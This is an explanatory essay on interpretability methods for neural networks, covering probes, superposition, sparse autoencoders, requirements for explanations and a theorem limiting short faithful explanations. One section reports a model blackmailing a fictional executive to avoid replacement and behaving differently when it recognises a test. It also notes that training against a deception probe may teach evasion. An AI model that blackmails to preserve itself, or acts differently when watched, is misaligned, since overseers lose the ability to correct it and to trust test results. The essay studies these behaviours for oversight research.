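# General interpretation methods for neural networks: what they should satisfy, where current ones fall short, and what stronger ones could provide

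## What interpreting a neural network means

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program that performs simple arithmetic steps using numerical settings learned from data rather than chosen by a programmer. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are very large neural networks. An interpretation method takes a trained network and returns claims about how or why it computes what it does, in a form that a person or another program can use. People need such methods because developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

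### A network small enough to read

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, sums the results and adds a fixed number called the bias. It then passes the total through a simple function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output is the unit's activation. Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the layer's activations are the list of numbers they produce for a given input.

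Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give an example with three units. The network computes "exclusive or" (XOR): the answer should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simplest kind cannot do this, so the example needs two layers. The first has two units, h₁ and h₂, and the second has one, the output y:

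$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$$
$$h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$
$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-2h_2)$$

Take the input (1, 1). The first unit gives 1 + 1 = 2. The second gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The output is 2 − 2×1 = 0, which is correct. The other three cases go the same way:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

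We can now interpret this network. The first unit counts how many inputs are on. The second, h₂, stays at 0 unless both are on. The output equals the count, except when both inputs are on and h₂ cancels it. If this explanation is right, removing h₂ should make only the last row of the table wrong. It does, since y becomes 2 there and the other rows stay the same. The table also shows that the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical activations in the first layer. The network has discarded which of the two inputs was on, so nothing that reads only that layer could recover it.

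The network has nine adjustable numbers, six weights and three biases, and the textbook specifies their values. A mid-sized language model such as Qwen3.5-27B has about 27 billion. Training sets all of them, and there are far too many to read one by one.

### Features, circuits, probes and saliency maps

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents internally. For example, the XOR network has a neuron dedicated to the feature "both inputs are on". Features in large networks rarely match single neurons this neatly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Because of neurons like this, researchers now often look for features in combinations of neurons, using tools such as sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a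 few items from a large learned dictionary).

A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. The whole XOR network is one circuit, whereas a circuit in a language model would be a small fraction of the network.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen property from activations. Probes are popular and take little compute. Their main weakness, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems, is that they can find information that merely correlates with what the network uses. The toy network shows how this happens. Suppose a probe has to detect "both inputs are on" from h₁ alone. The rule "h₁ is above 1.5" is right every time, yet the network makes its correction through h₂.

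A saliency map scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it influenced one particular output. With the input (1, 0), flipping either number changes the output from 1 to 0, so a map made by flipping inputs would give both numbers the same score. Those scores are correct, but they leave out the counting that happens between input and output.

### Why test results may not settle the matter

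The XOR network has two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, so a tester can learn everything it does on them by running four trials, without looking inside. If the tester skips (1, 1), a different network that lacks h₂ and outputs h₁ would give the same three outputs. The tester could still tell the two networks apart by looking at their weights.

Like the tester who skipped a row, anyone who tests a language model leaves some cases unchecked. In a statement on 3 December 2026, reproduced in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, OpenAI acknowledged that developers want models to behave as intended "across far more situations than we can ever test". The unchecked cases matter more if they differ from the tested ones in a way that affects the model's behaviour, and they could, because a model may be able to recognise a test.

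Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 behaved differently when it concluded that it was being evaluated. The model played an agent in charge of a fictional company's email. From the messages it could learn that an executive was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair. The researchers added a notice telling the model to first work out whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, it concluded that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and that the situation was real 21.4% of the time; in the rest it did not commit to either. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation. A safety team that saw only the runs it called an evaluation would have underestimated the blackmail rate in the runs it called real by a factor of about eight.

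The researchers did not randomly assign these conclusions to the model, so the runs may have differed in other ways too. A model's written reasoning also need not match the process that produces its action. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that it is very difficult to establish what a model "truly believes" about its situation, at least without sophisticated interpretability.

Claude Opus 4 is also an old model now. According to Parameter, a news site that relays Anthropic's figures, the blackmail rate fell to zero with Claude Haiku 4.5 and stayed there in later models. That may well be a real improvement, but a model would score zero whether it had lost the tendency to blackmail or had become good at spotting this kind of test.

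Models are getting better at spotting tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript ranks as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, was between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal that it has spotted a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked after the fact, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests far more often than its predecessor Opus 4.5 (45.5% against 12.5%), but it brought the subject up unprompted less often (2.3% against 11.0%).

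Safety tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gap as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points on a test of whether agents respect warnings. The gap seemed to depend on the model's guess about the purpose of the test. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, while naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the success rate strongly up or down. The tests matched the real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, test scores can't be corrected by assuming that they always err in one direction.

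Researchers can look inside the network for evidence that a model recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple probe distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. It is harder to determine whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. To study this, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a § sign in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. The sign showed them, for each run, whether the model had recognised an evaluation. They then tried ten probes and two newer kinds of reading tool on the activations from before the sign appeared, and none reliably detected this recognition. The tools had learned from the model as it was before this training, which may have made them less accurate, though the researchers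 consider their setting an easy one in several respects.

### Where the question comes from

So there is a reason to want better methods, but what would make a method better? Kirk, Dorner and Gavenčiak raised that question in May 2020 in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). They named three ways interpretability could help with alignment.

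The post by Kirk and colleagues places the study of "viable general interpretation methods and their desiderata, future strong versions, promises & limits" between two other kinds of work. One is developing a more formal theory of what it means to interpret or understand an algorithm, which some lines of research need before they can start, such as the game theory of programs that can read each other's source code. The other is using interpretability in today's experiments to help researchers see more in the results they already have. The study of general methods aims to find out how interpretability might be useful in proposals and scenarios that nobody has met or thought of yet. Kirk and colleagues judged this work likely to be valuable in the long term and neglected by mainstream machine learning, but they did little of it themselves beyond going through the alignment proposals of the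 day.

They also distinguished two kinds of use that differ in how good a method has to be. Some answer a research question, such as whether truth-telling is the best strategy in a debate between two AIs. People need to answer it only once and can spend years on it. Others are tasks, such as checking whether a given AI will allow people to switch it off. Someone has to repeat the task for every new system, so the method must be fast and reliable as well as correct.

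### Five goals, and one to avoid

An earlier companion post by the same group asks what people want interpretation methods for, and lists five goals.

The first is to predict what a model will do in new situations. The post proposes a demanding check, in which people are given the explanation but not the model and try to construct inputs that produce a chosen behaviour. If they had access to the model, they could find such inputs by trial and error, and their success would prove nothing about the explanation.

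Assurance of properties is broader, because the user wants a justified claim about all relevant inputs, such as "the model never acts against human interests". The strongest assurance would be a mathematical proof, but weaker evidence also helps. For example, if the training examples that most influenced a decision are unrelated to it, the model has probably learned a coincidental pattern in its data.

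Persuasion is unlike the other goals because a developer may want to convince an auditor or a customer that a model has some property whether or not it does. The post says no researcher sets out to do this, but it can happen by accident when the people who build a method have no good way to check it and keep whatever looks convincing. The post's example is an attractive picture that seems to show the model doing the right thing but does not depend on the model's weights.

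The remaining two are practical. Improving performance means finding weaknesses, such as unbalanced training data, and fixing them. Debugging means finding where the system differs from what its makers intended, for example because someone mislabelled the training data.

Many methods aim at none of these goals directly and instead try to give the user a general understanding of the model. The post argues that the only way to check whether this understanding is genuine may be to see whether it helps the user reach one of the listed goals, since a sense of having understood is no evidence. Persuasion can't count as one of the goals for this purpose, because a false sense of understanding achieves it perfectly. The Activation Atlas, a visual map of the features in an image classifier, is an example of a method that passed this test, because people who studied it could fool the classifier by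 combining ordinary photographs. Sharkey and colleagues later used the same idea to define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals.

In the earlier post, the group held that a human should normally be the final recipient of a method's output. By May 2020, they had come to think that in some uses no human would need to see the output, because another AI would use it to judge or train the model.

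### What makes a method general

A general method works across models, tasks and questions without being rebuilt for each. The reading of the XOR network above is not general in any of these ways, because it consists of remarks about three particular units. Most real methods are partly general. The same procedure can train a probe on almost any network, but each probe answers one question, and each new question needs new labelled examples. An Activation Oracle, one of the tools that Donnelly and colleagues tried, is a copy of a language model trained further to answer questions in plain English about an activation. It can take any question, but each model under study needs its own copy.

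How general an interpretation method is differs from whether its explanations are global or local. A global explanation covers how a network behaves across a whole class of inputs, and a local one covers a single decision. Saliency maps, for example, are a fairly general method but yield only local explanations. The account of the XOR network is global but not at all general.

Generality across questions is the hardest kind to achieve and matters most for scenarios nobody has considered. Sharkey and colleagues divide current work into two approaches. Some researchers begin with a concept and look for the part of the network that represents it. Others take the network apart and then ask what each part does, which the review calls reverse engineering. The first approach can find only what somebody thought to look for. For example, the review mentions a small network that had learned modular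 addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect. People might do such sums by carrying digits, but a probe for carried digits would have missed the network's method.

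## Deciding what the method must satisfy

For years, researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) identified five reasons that papers gave for wanting interpretable models: trust, clues about causes, good performance in unfamiliar conditions, information for human decision-makers, and fairness. All five come from a gap between the score that training maximises and what people need from the model in use. One of Lipton's examples is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, they would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

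In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that the need for explanations arises because people can't write down everything they want from a system, a problem the paper calls incompleteness. They think nobody needs an explanation when nothing serious depends on the output, or when long use has already shown that the system works, as with sorting mail by postal code, for example.

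Most of the criteria for a method in these two papers and later work fall under eight requirements: dependence on the trained model, faithfulness, completeness, assurance, legibility, usefulness beyond simpler methods, generality, and robustness to optimisation.

### Dependence on the trained model, and faithfulness

A method depends on the trained model if its output changes when the learned weights change. Otherwise, its output reflects only the input or the reader's expectations. *Interpretability in ML*, a blog overview of the field, describes a comparison in which saliency maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the shapes in a photograph without using the network. Anyone judging by eye could have mistaken an outline of the photograph for evidence about the model. A common check is to replace the learned weights with random ones. *Natural Language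 Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats the criterion that a method explains nothing about the model if its output stays the same after this replacement.

Faithfulness is stricter, because the explanation has to match the computation the network actually performs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They give the example of a system with an extra component that is trained on human-written justifications to write one for each decision. This training makes the component better at producing what a person would say, but doesn't guarantee that its justifications describe what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will act on it.

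Faithfulness comes in degrees, and a test of it must be one that the explanation could fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which is how well an explanation predicts the network's outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which is how closely the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activations at each layer.

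The three-unit XOR network shows why the difference matters. Someone might claim that it subtracts one input from the other and drops any minus sign. The claim is behaviourally faithful, because it gives the right output in all four rows of the table. But it is wrong about the steps, because the subtraction gives 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1), while the network's first layer produces the activations (0, 0) for the first and (2, 1) for the second. The claim also fails on inputs outside the table, such as (2, 0), where it predicts 2 but the network outputs 0.

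### Completeness and assurance

An explanation is complete if it leaves out nothing that matters to the behaviour being explained. "The first unit counts how many inputs are on" is faithful to the XOR network, but it omits the correction the other unit makes when both inputs are on. In a large model, the omitted part could be what a safety team is looking for.

A method must describe how the parts combine as well as what each part does. In the XOR network, the output is h₁ − 2h₂. If we change the 2 to a 1, the first unit still counts the inputs that are on and the second still detects that both are on, so both descriptions remain true. But the output for (1, 1) is now 2 − 1 = 1, so the network computes "or" instead of "exclusive or".

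Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point about neural networks in general. Researchers know every weight, can change any of them and can easily understand what each part does, but they still don't understand the whole system. Sometimes even the meaning of a part depends on the others. Lipton mentions models that estimate flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also accounts for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

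The same problem applies to whole products, which often combine a language model with tools, search procedures or other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect explanations of the model alone to be inadequate for such systems. They compare groups of interacting AIs to a flock of birds or a market, whose behaviour is hard to work out by studying one member.

Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail, so users need assurance, meaning a justified claim about all relevant inputs. A method can meet every earlier requirement and still lack assurance, because its explanation may be faithful and complete on every input the researchers tried without any argument that this will hold for other inputs. The pneumonia model could have passed any number of tests on past hospital records, because the hospitals had treated all those patients in the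 old way.

### Legibility and usefulness beyond simpler methods

An explanation is legible if the intended reader can understand and use it. The strictest version, which Lipton calls simulatability, requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The XOR network meets this standard, since a person can work out the whole table by hand in a few minutes. Lipton adds that size can matter more than the type of model. A long enough list of rules may be harder to follow than a small neural network, even though people often call rule lists and decision trees interpretable.

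Legibility also depends on the reader. A doctor at a bedside has little time for an explanation, whereas a scientist may have days. If the reader is another program, the explanation need not be in words, as long as the program can act on it correctly. Brevity alone doesn't make an explanation legible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that compressing a file into a zip archive makes it shorter but no easier to understand.

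Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three levels of evaluation, which differ in how close they come to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, the people who will use the explanation do their real work with it. For example, doctors would make diagnoses with its help, and researchers would check whether the doctors made fewer mistakes. This is the most convincing of the three levels and the most expensive.

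Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task, so volunteers can replace specialists. The volunteers might see an explanation and an input, then predict the model's output or say what would have to change for the output to be different. Asking them to predict the correct answer would test something else, since the model may be wrong.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a measurable proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as how few items it contains, instead of testing it on people. This avoids the expense of a human study, but the score means little unless earlier studies with people have shown that the proxy correlates with understanding.

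Human-grounded tests mostly measure legibility. Testing usefulness requires a real task and a comparison with a simpler method, because almost any information about a model helps a little. A method meets this requirement if people do the task better with it than with the simpler one. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing how much the method helps with how much explanations written by humans help other people do the same task. For a safety team, the simpler method could be reading the model's answers or training a probe. If the team finds the same flaws just as quickly that way, the more elaborate method fails this requirement, however faithful and legible it is.

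### Generality and robustness to optimisation

A general method must work across models, tasks and questions, and it must also scale. The amount of computing and human time it needs must remain practical on a network with billions of weights.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest recording how general each method is in a large table, with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell would show how well the method served that task, and a general method would do well in every cell of its column. Filling in the table would be slow because each cell needs its own experiment with people, and one impressive result fills only one cell.

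Interpretation methods can probably be only so general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that no procedure can find the best explanation for every model, kind of data and purpose, because every procedure builds in assumptions about how networks work. Sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that a network represents its features as a sum in which only a few are active at once. If a network represents something differently, a sparse autoencoder may miss it or split it into misleading pieces.

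Robustness to optimisation means that a method stays accurate when developers use its output to train or select models. Lipton describes a similar problem in credit scoring. Credit scores depend partly on how much of their available credit people use, so applicants can raise their scores by requesting a higher limit and spending the same amount, even though this makes them no more able to repay. Training could unintentionally make an interpretation method misleading in a similar way. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, training may remove the deception, or it may only change the activations so that the probe no longer detects it. The probe's output would be the same in both cases.

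This requirement can conflict with usefulness, because the better a method is at finding faults, the more tempting it is to train models on its findings, and that training may stop the method from working.

### Why a short explanation cannot cover everything

Legibility also conflicts with completeness. Suppose an AI answers yes or no in each of 1,000 situations. It could behave in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different ways, but an explanation 100 bits (zeros or ones) long can take only 2¹⁰⁰ forms. At most one behaviour in every 2⁹⁰⁰ can therefore have its own explanation. The rest must share, and a reader can't learn from a shared explanation what the AI does in the situations where those behaviours differ.

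Counting alone doesn't show that any particular AI lacks a short explanation. An AI that outputs "yes" whenever the temperature is above 20 degrees has a short explanation, however many situations it faces. To show that an AI has none, we need a reason to think that its behaviour follows no short rule. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) argue that the AI's environment can provide this reason, because if the right answers follow no short rule, an AI that gets them right can't follow one either.

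Suzuki and Wang prove that four conditions, each defined precisely, cannot all hold: the environment is complex, the AI performs well, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful.

They measure the complexity of the environment by the conditional Kolmogorov complexity C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that turns a question x into its right answer y. They measure performance by −log₂ Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability that the AI gives to the right answer. This is 0 bits if the AI is certain of the right answer, 1 bit if it gives it a probability of one half, and 10 bits at about one in a thousand.

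An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang use only one of its requirements, that the explanation be short. This requirement is needed because a model's own weights are a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour but are too long to read. Even a small model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits, and someone reading day and night at about 4 billion bits a year would need 14 years to finish it.

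For every AI, question and answer, the theorem gives

$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)+L|e|+2\log_2(L|e|+1)\;\ge\;C(y\mid x)+c$$

Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the largest number of bits needed for one character, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI or the question. The logarithm containing L|e| is small by comparison. If we ignore it and the constant, the AI's error and the length of the explanation must add up to at least the complexity of the answer. The same holds on average over all the questions and answers in the environment.

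The proof turns the explanation into part of a program that prints the answer. Since the explanation is completely faithful, a computer can work out from it the probability the AI assigns to each possible answer. A standard technique, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, then gives more probable answers shorter codes, using about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits for the answer y. A program made up of a decoder, the explanation and the code for y will print y. It also needs a few bits to mark where the explanation ends, which account for the extra logarithm. The inequality follows because the shortest program that prints y can't be longer than this one.

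We can apply this to the 1,000 situations by treating them as one question and the list of right answers as y. If the list has no pattern, C(y | x) is about 1,000 bits. An AI that is certain of every right answer has an error of 0, so, ignoring the constant, its explanation needs about 980 bits, or 140 characters of plain English text. An AI that tosses a coin each time has an error of 1,000 bits, and "it tosses a coin" is a complete explanation. If the right answers follow a simple rule, C(y | x) is small, and the AI can be both accurate and easy to explain.

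### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's "complete faithfulness" requires an explanation to be right about everything the AI might output, so it combines faithfulness and completeness. The theorem still allows short explanations that are entirely true about one question. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 situations involve weapons, and a user wants to know whether the AI says yes in any of them. The answer takes a single bit and can be exactly right. It doesn't distinguish between AIs that behave differently in other situations, which the user didn't ask about. Finding a short answer may still take a lot of work, because someone has to check all 50 situations or find an argument that covers them.

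Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and they leave limits on partly faithful explanations to future work. They conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations will never be completely faithful. That seems right for explanations of everything a large model does, but it doesn't justify a false answer to a narrow question.

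The theorem also requires almost nothing of an explanation of a single yes/no decision. It formally applies to explanations of the AI's behaviour on one input, but a program can always print an answer by containing it, so C(y | x) is never much larger than the length of the answer. The theorem constrains explanations substantially when the output is long, such as an essay or an image. It can also do so when the explanation has to cover the network's activations, which Suzuki and Wang allow for by counting them as part of the output.

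The constant matters too, because it includes the length of the program that reads the explanation. A reader who already knows a lot can manage with a shorter explanation. If the reader is a language model with billions of weights, the constant could be so large that the theorem sets no limit. In that case the proof can't rule out short explanations for such a reader, but it doesn't show that they exist.

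Nobody can calculate how complex a real environment is in this sense. Suzuki and Wang consider it likely that human language is complex enough, because programs wrote poor text before very large models existed, but they call this a hypothesis. Another option is to accept lower performance and use a simpler AI that people can explain in full.

### Weighting the requirements by use

No method can have every desirable property, so someone judging a method has to know what it is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that people who want to make crude changes to a model need a different level of precision from people who want guarantees about it. More precision isn't always better, because a maximally precise explanation would include a lot of noise. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest asking whether the user needs to understand a general pattern or one decision, how much time and expertise the user has, and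 which part of the problem people could not specify.

Every honest use of an interpretation method requires its output to depend on the trained model. If a method gives the same output for a trained network and a random one, nobody can learn anything about the trained network from it. The other requirements can matter more or less, depending on the use.

For debugging, usefulness and legibility matter most. A wrong hint does little harm, because the developer can discover the mistake by trying the fix and loses only an afternoon. An explanation can be incomplete as long as it points to the fault, and a method may be worth having even if it works on only one model.

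The one-off research questions that Kirk and colleagues described have nearly the opposite requirements. Speed and scale matter little, but faithfulness and completeness matter a great deal, because later work may rely on the answer and researchers may have no quick way to tell if it is wrong.

A company deciding whether to release a model needs assurance above all, along with completeness for the property in question. Suppose the claim is that the model will never help to build a weapon. A method that explains 95% of the model's behaviour could still miss the mechanism that makes the claim false. The explanation can be somewhat less legible if another program can check the details, but people still have to understand which property the program checked and on which inputs. If the company also used the method's output while training the model, robustness to optimisation is just as important,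 because the training may have led the model to produce reassuring results even if the claim is false.

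## Choosing the units of explanation

Before a method can explain a network, it has to divide the network into parts, and a poor division can make a correct explanation useless. The XOR network was easy to read because both units in its first layer had simple meanings. Suppose we instead described that layer by the units' sum, u = h₁ + h₂, and their difference, v = h₁ − h₂. This loses no information, because we can recover h₁ and h₂ from u and v. The difference has a simple meaning, since it is 1 whenever at least one input is on. But the sum takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 3 in the four rows of the table, which match no familiar idea, and the output becomes 1.5v − 0.5u. This description is correct, but few readers would see from it that the network computes "exclusive or".

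In a large network, nobody knows in advance which parts an explanation should use as its units. Many single neurons, the obvious candidates, are polysemantic, meaning that they seem to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 seems to respond to both cats and cars.

A neuron can be polysemantic because the network represents features along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose feature A raises two neurons equally, while feature B raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both features, but their sum depends only on A and their difference only on B. A researcher who used the sum and difference as units would therefore see each feature separately. Superposition is harder to deal with because the layer holds more features than it has neurons.

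### Superposition: three features in two numbers

Take a layer whose activation is just two numbers, which may be negative, and suppose the network needs to store three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$a=(1,\,0)\qquad b=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)\qquad c=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

When several features are present, the network adds their directions. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, number by number, sums the results, and applies ReLU.

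| Features present | Activation | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network reads a feature perfectly when only that feature is present. When two are present, their readings fall to half the correct value, and when all three are present, the readings fall to zero. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are rare. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 1% of the cases where any is present. That share rises to more than half when each feature is present half the time.

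Someone who studies the first number alone can't tell B from C, because both make it −0.5. The number looks polysemantic, although the network can separate the features by using both numbers.

Two numbers can hold even more features if more interference between them is acceptable. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) describes five concepts packed into two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together might be mistaken for "apple". A layer with thousands of numbers has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles, so any two features interfere less. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) describes recent evidence that real networks store features this way.

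### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are in superposition, a researcher needs a way to find their directions without knowing in advance what the features are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns these directions as the items of its dictionary.

The researcher first runs the network on a large amount of text and saves the activations of one layer. An encoder then turns each activation x into a list of amounts f, one for every item in the dictionary:

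$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e)$$

The weights W_e and biases b_e are learned. The dictionary usually has many times more items than x has numbers, but most amounts should be 0 for any one activation. A decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each item's direction dᵢ by its amount and adding a fixed starting point b_d:

$$\hat x=b_d+\sum_i f_i d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make the following loss small on average:

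$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the total amount used multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Each direction must have length 1, since otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by using long directions in tiny amounts. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest amounts.

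The three features show why this can work. A dictionary containing a, b and c describes feature B with one item in the amount 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary with items pointing along the two original numbers also rebuilds the activation exactly, but it needs 0.5 of one item and 0.87 of the other, for a penalty of 1.37λ. The penalty therefore favours the dictionary that contains the real features. It also makes the amounts slightly too small. With λ = 0.1, the sum of error and penalty is lowest when the amount for B is 0.95, because the reduction in penalty outweighs the small error.

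Finally, a person or a language model reads the texts in which each item has its largest amounts and writes a label for the item, such as "legal language". The label is a guess, and the loss doesn't measure whether it is correct.

### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

The loss is lower for shorter descriptions, and the shortest description doesn't always use the network's own features. Suppose a network has one direction for "animal" and another, at right angles to it, for what distinguishes dogs from other animals. A text about a dog activates both. A dictionary with those two directions needs an amount of 1 for each, which gives a penalty of 2λ. A single "dog" item pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activation with an amount of 1.41, which gives a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training may therefore leave the dictionary with an "animal" item that is active for cats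 and horses but not for dogs.

Researchers call this absorption. It's a serious problem for anyone who relies on labels, because the texts that activate the "animal" item are all about animals and don't show what is missing. For the same reason, a safety team that watches an item labelled "deception" could miss a particular kind of deception.

Features can also split as the dictionary grows. A small dictionary might have one item for dogs, while a larger one has separate items for poodles and terriers and perhaps none for dogs in general. Both may rebuild the activations well, and the loss doesn't determine which level of detail matches the network's computation.

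Dictionaries also differ between training runs, because each run starts from random numbers and many dictionaries can do about equally well. For example, if three equally common features are at right angles and a dictionary has room for only two, leaving out any one of them gives the same loss, so which one is missing depends on chance. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) says that different teams that mapped the same AI reported different results.

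SAEs also have weaknesses on several of the other requirements. They can find readable items even in untrained networks, and they often do no better than simpler methods on practical tasks. As Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, their reconstructions also leave out enough to damage the model's predictions badly. A better dictionary might reduce these problems, but *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the project's underlying assumption that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model.

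### Splitting the weights, or training a simpler network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a network's activations, whereas parameter decomposition, introduced in 2025, divides up the network's weights. It writes the weights as a sum of simple pieces, then estimates which pieces the network needs for each input by removing the others and checking that the output stays the same. Training adjusts the pieces so that they add up to the original weights and each input needs as few of them as possible.

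The first layer of the XOR network has four weights, all equal to 1. Parameter decomposition could describe them as a single piece that adds the two inputs and sends the total to both units. Someone studying the neurons one at a time would describe the same addition twice. The pieces are parts of the mechanism, so identifying them comes closer to explaining what the network does with a feature. Finding the pieces takes a lot of computation, and researchers first demonstrated the idea on toy networks.

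In November 2025, OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by training language models in which most of the weights had to be zero. Each neuron in such a model connects to only a few others, so the circuit for a behaviour is small. For example, one model had to close quoted text in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer detects the opening mark and whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that moves information between words, then carries this to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark.

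These circuits are much easier to follow than those in ordinary models. However, models with such circuits need far more computing power to match the ability of ordinary models, and their circuits may differ from those in the models people already use.

### The case for going back to neurons

All these methods assume that an ordinary network's neurons are hard to read. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata on 15 October 2026, argues that this assumption is mostly wrong, though he calls the essay informal and its main claim a working hypothesis. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the view he now rejects. He co-wrote the 2020 article that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and he started OpenAI's 2023 project to explain neurons automatically.

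He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. "V shapes" is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it covers images that the old label didn't predict. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

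The 2020 article also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and his co-author Chris Olah interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stored the car feature among the dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the structure this interpretation requires.

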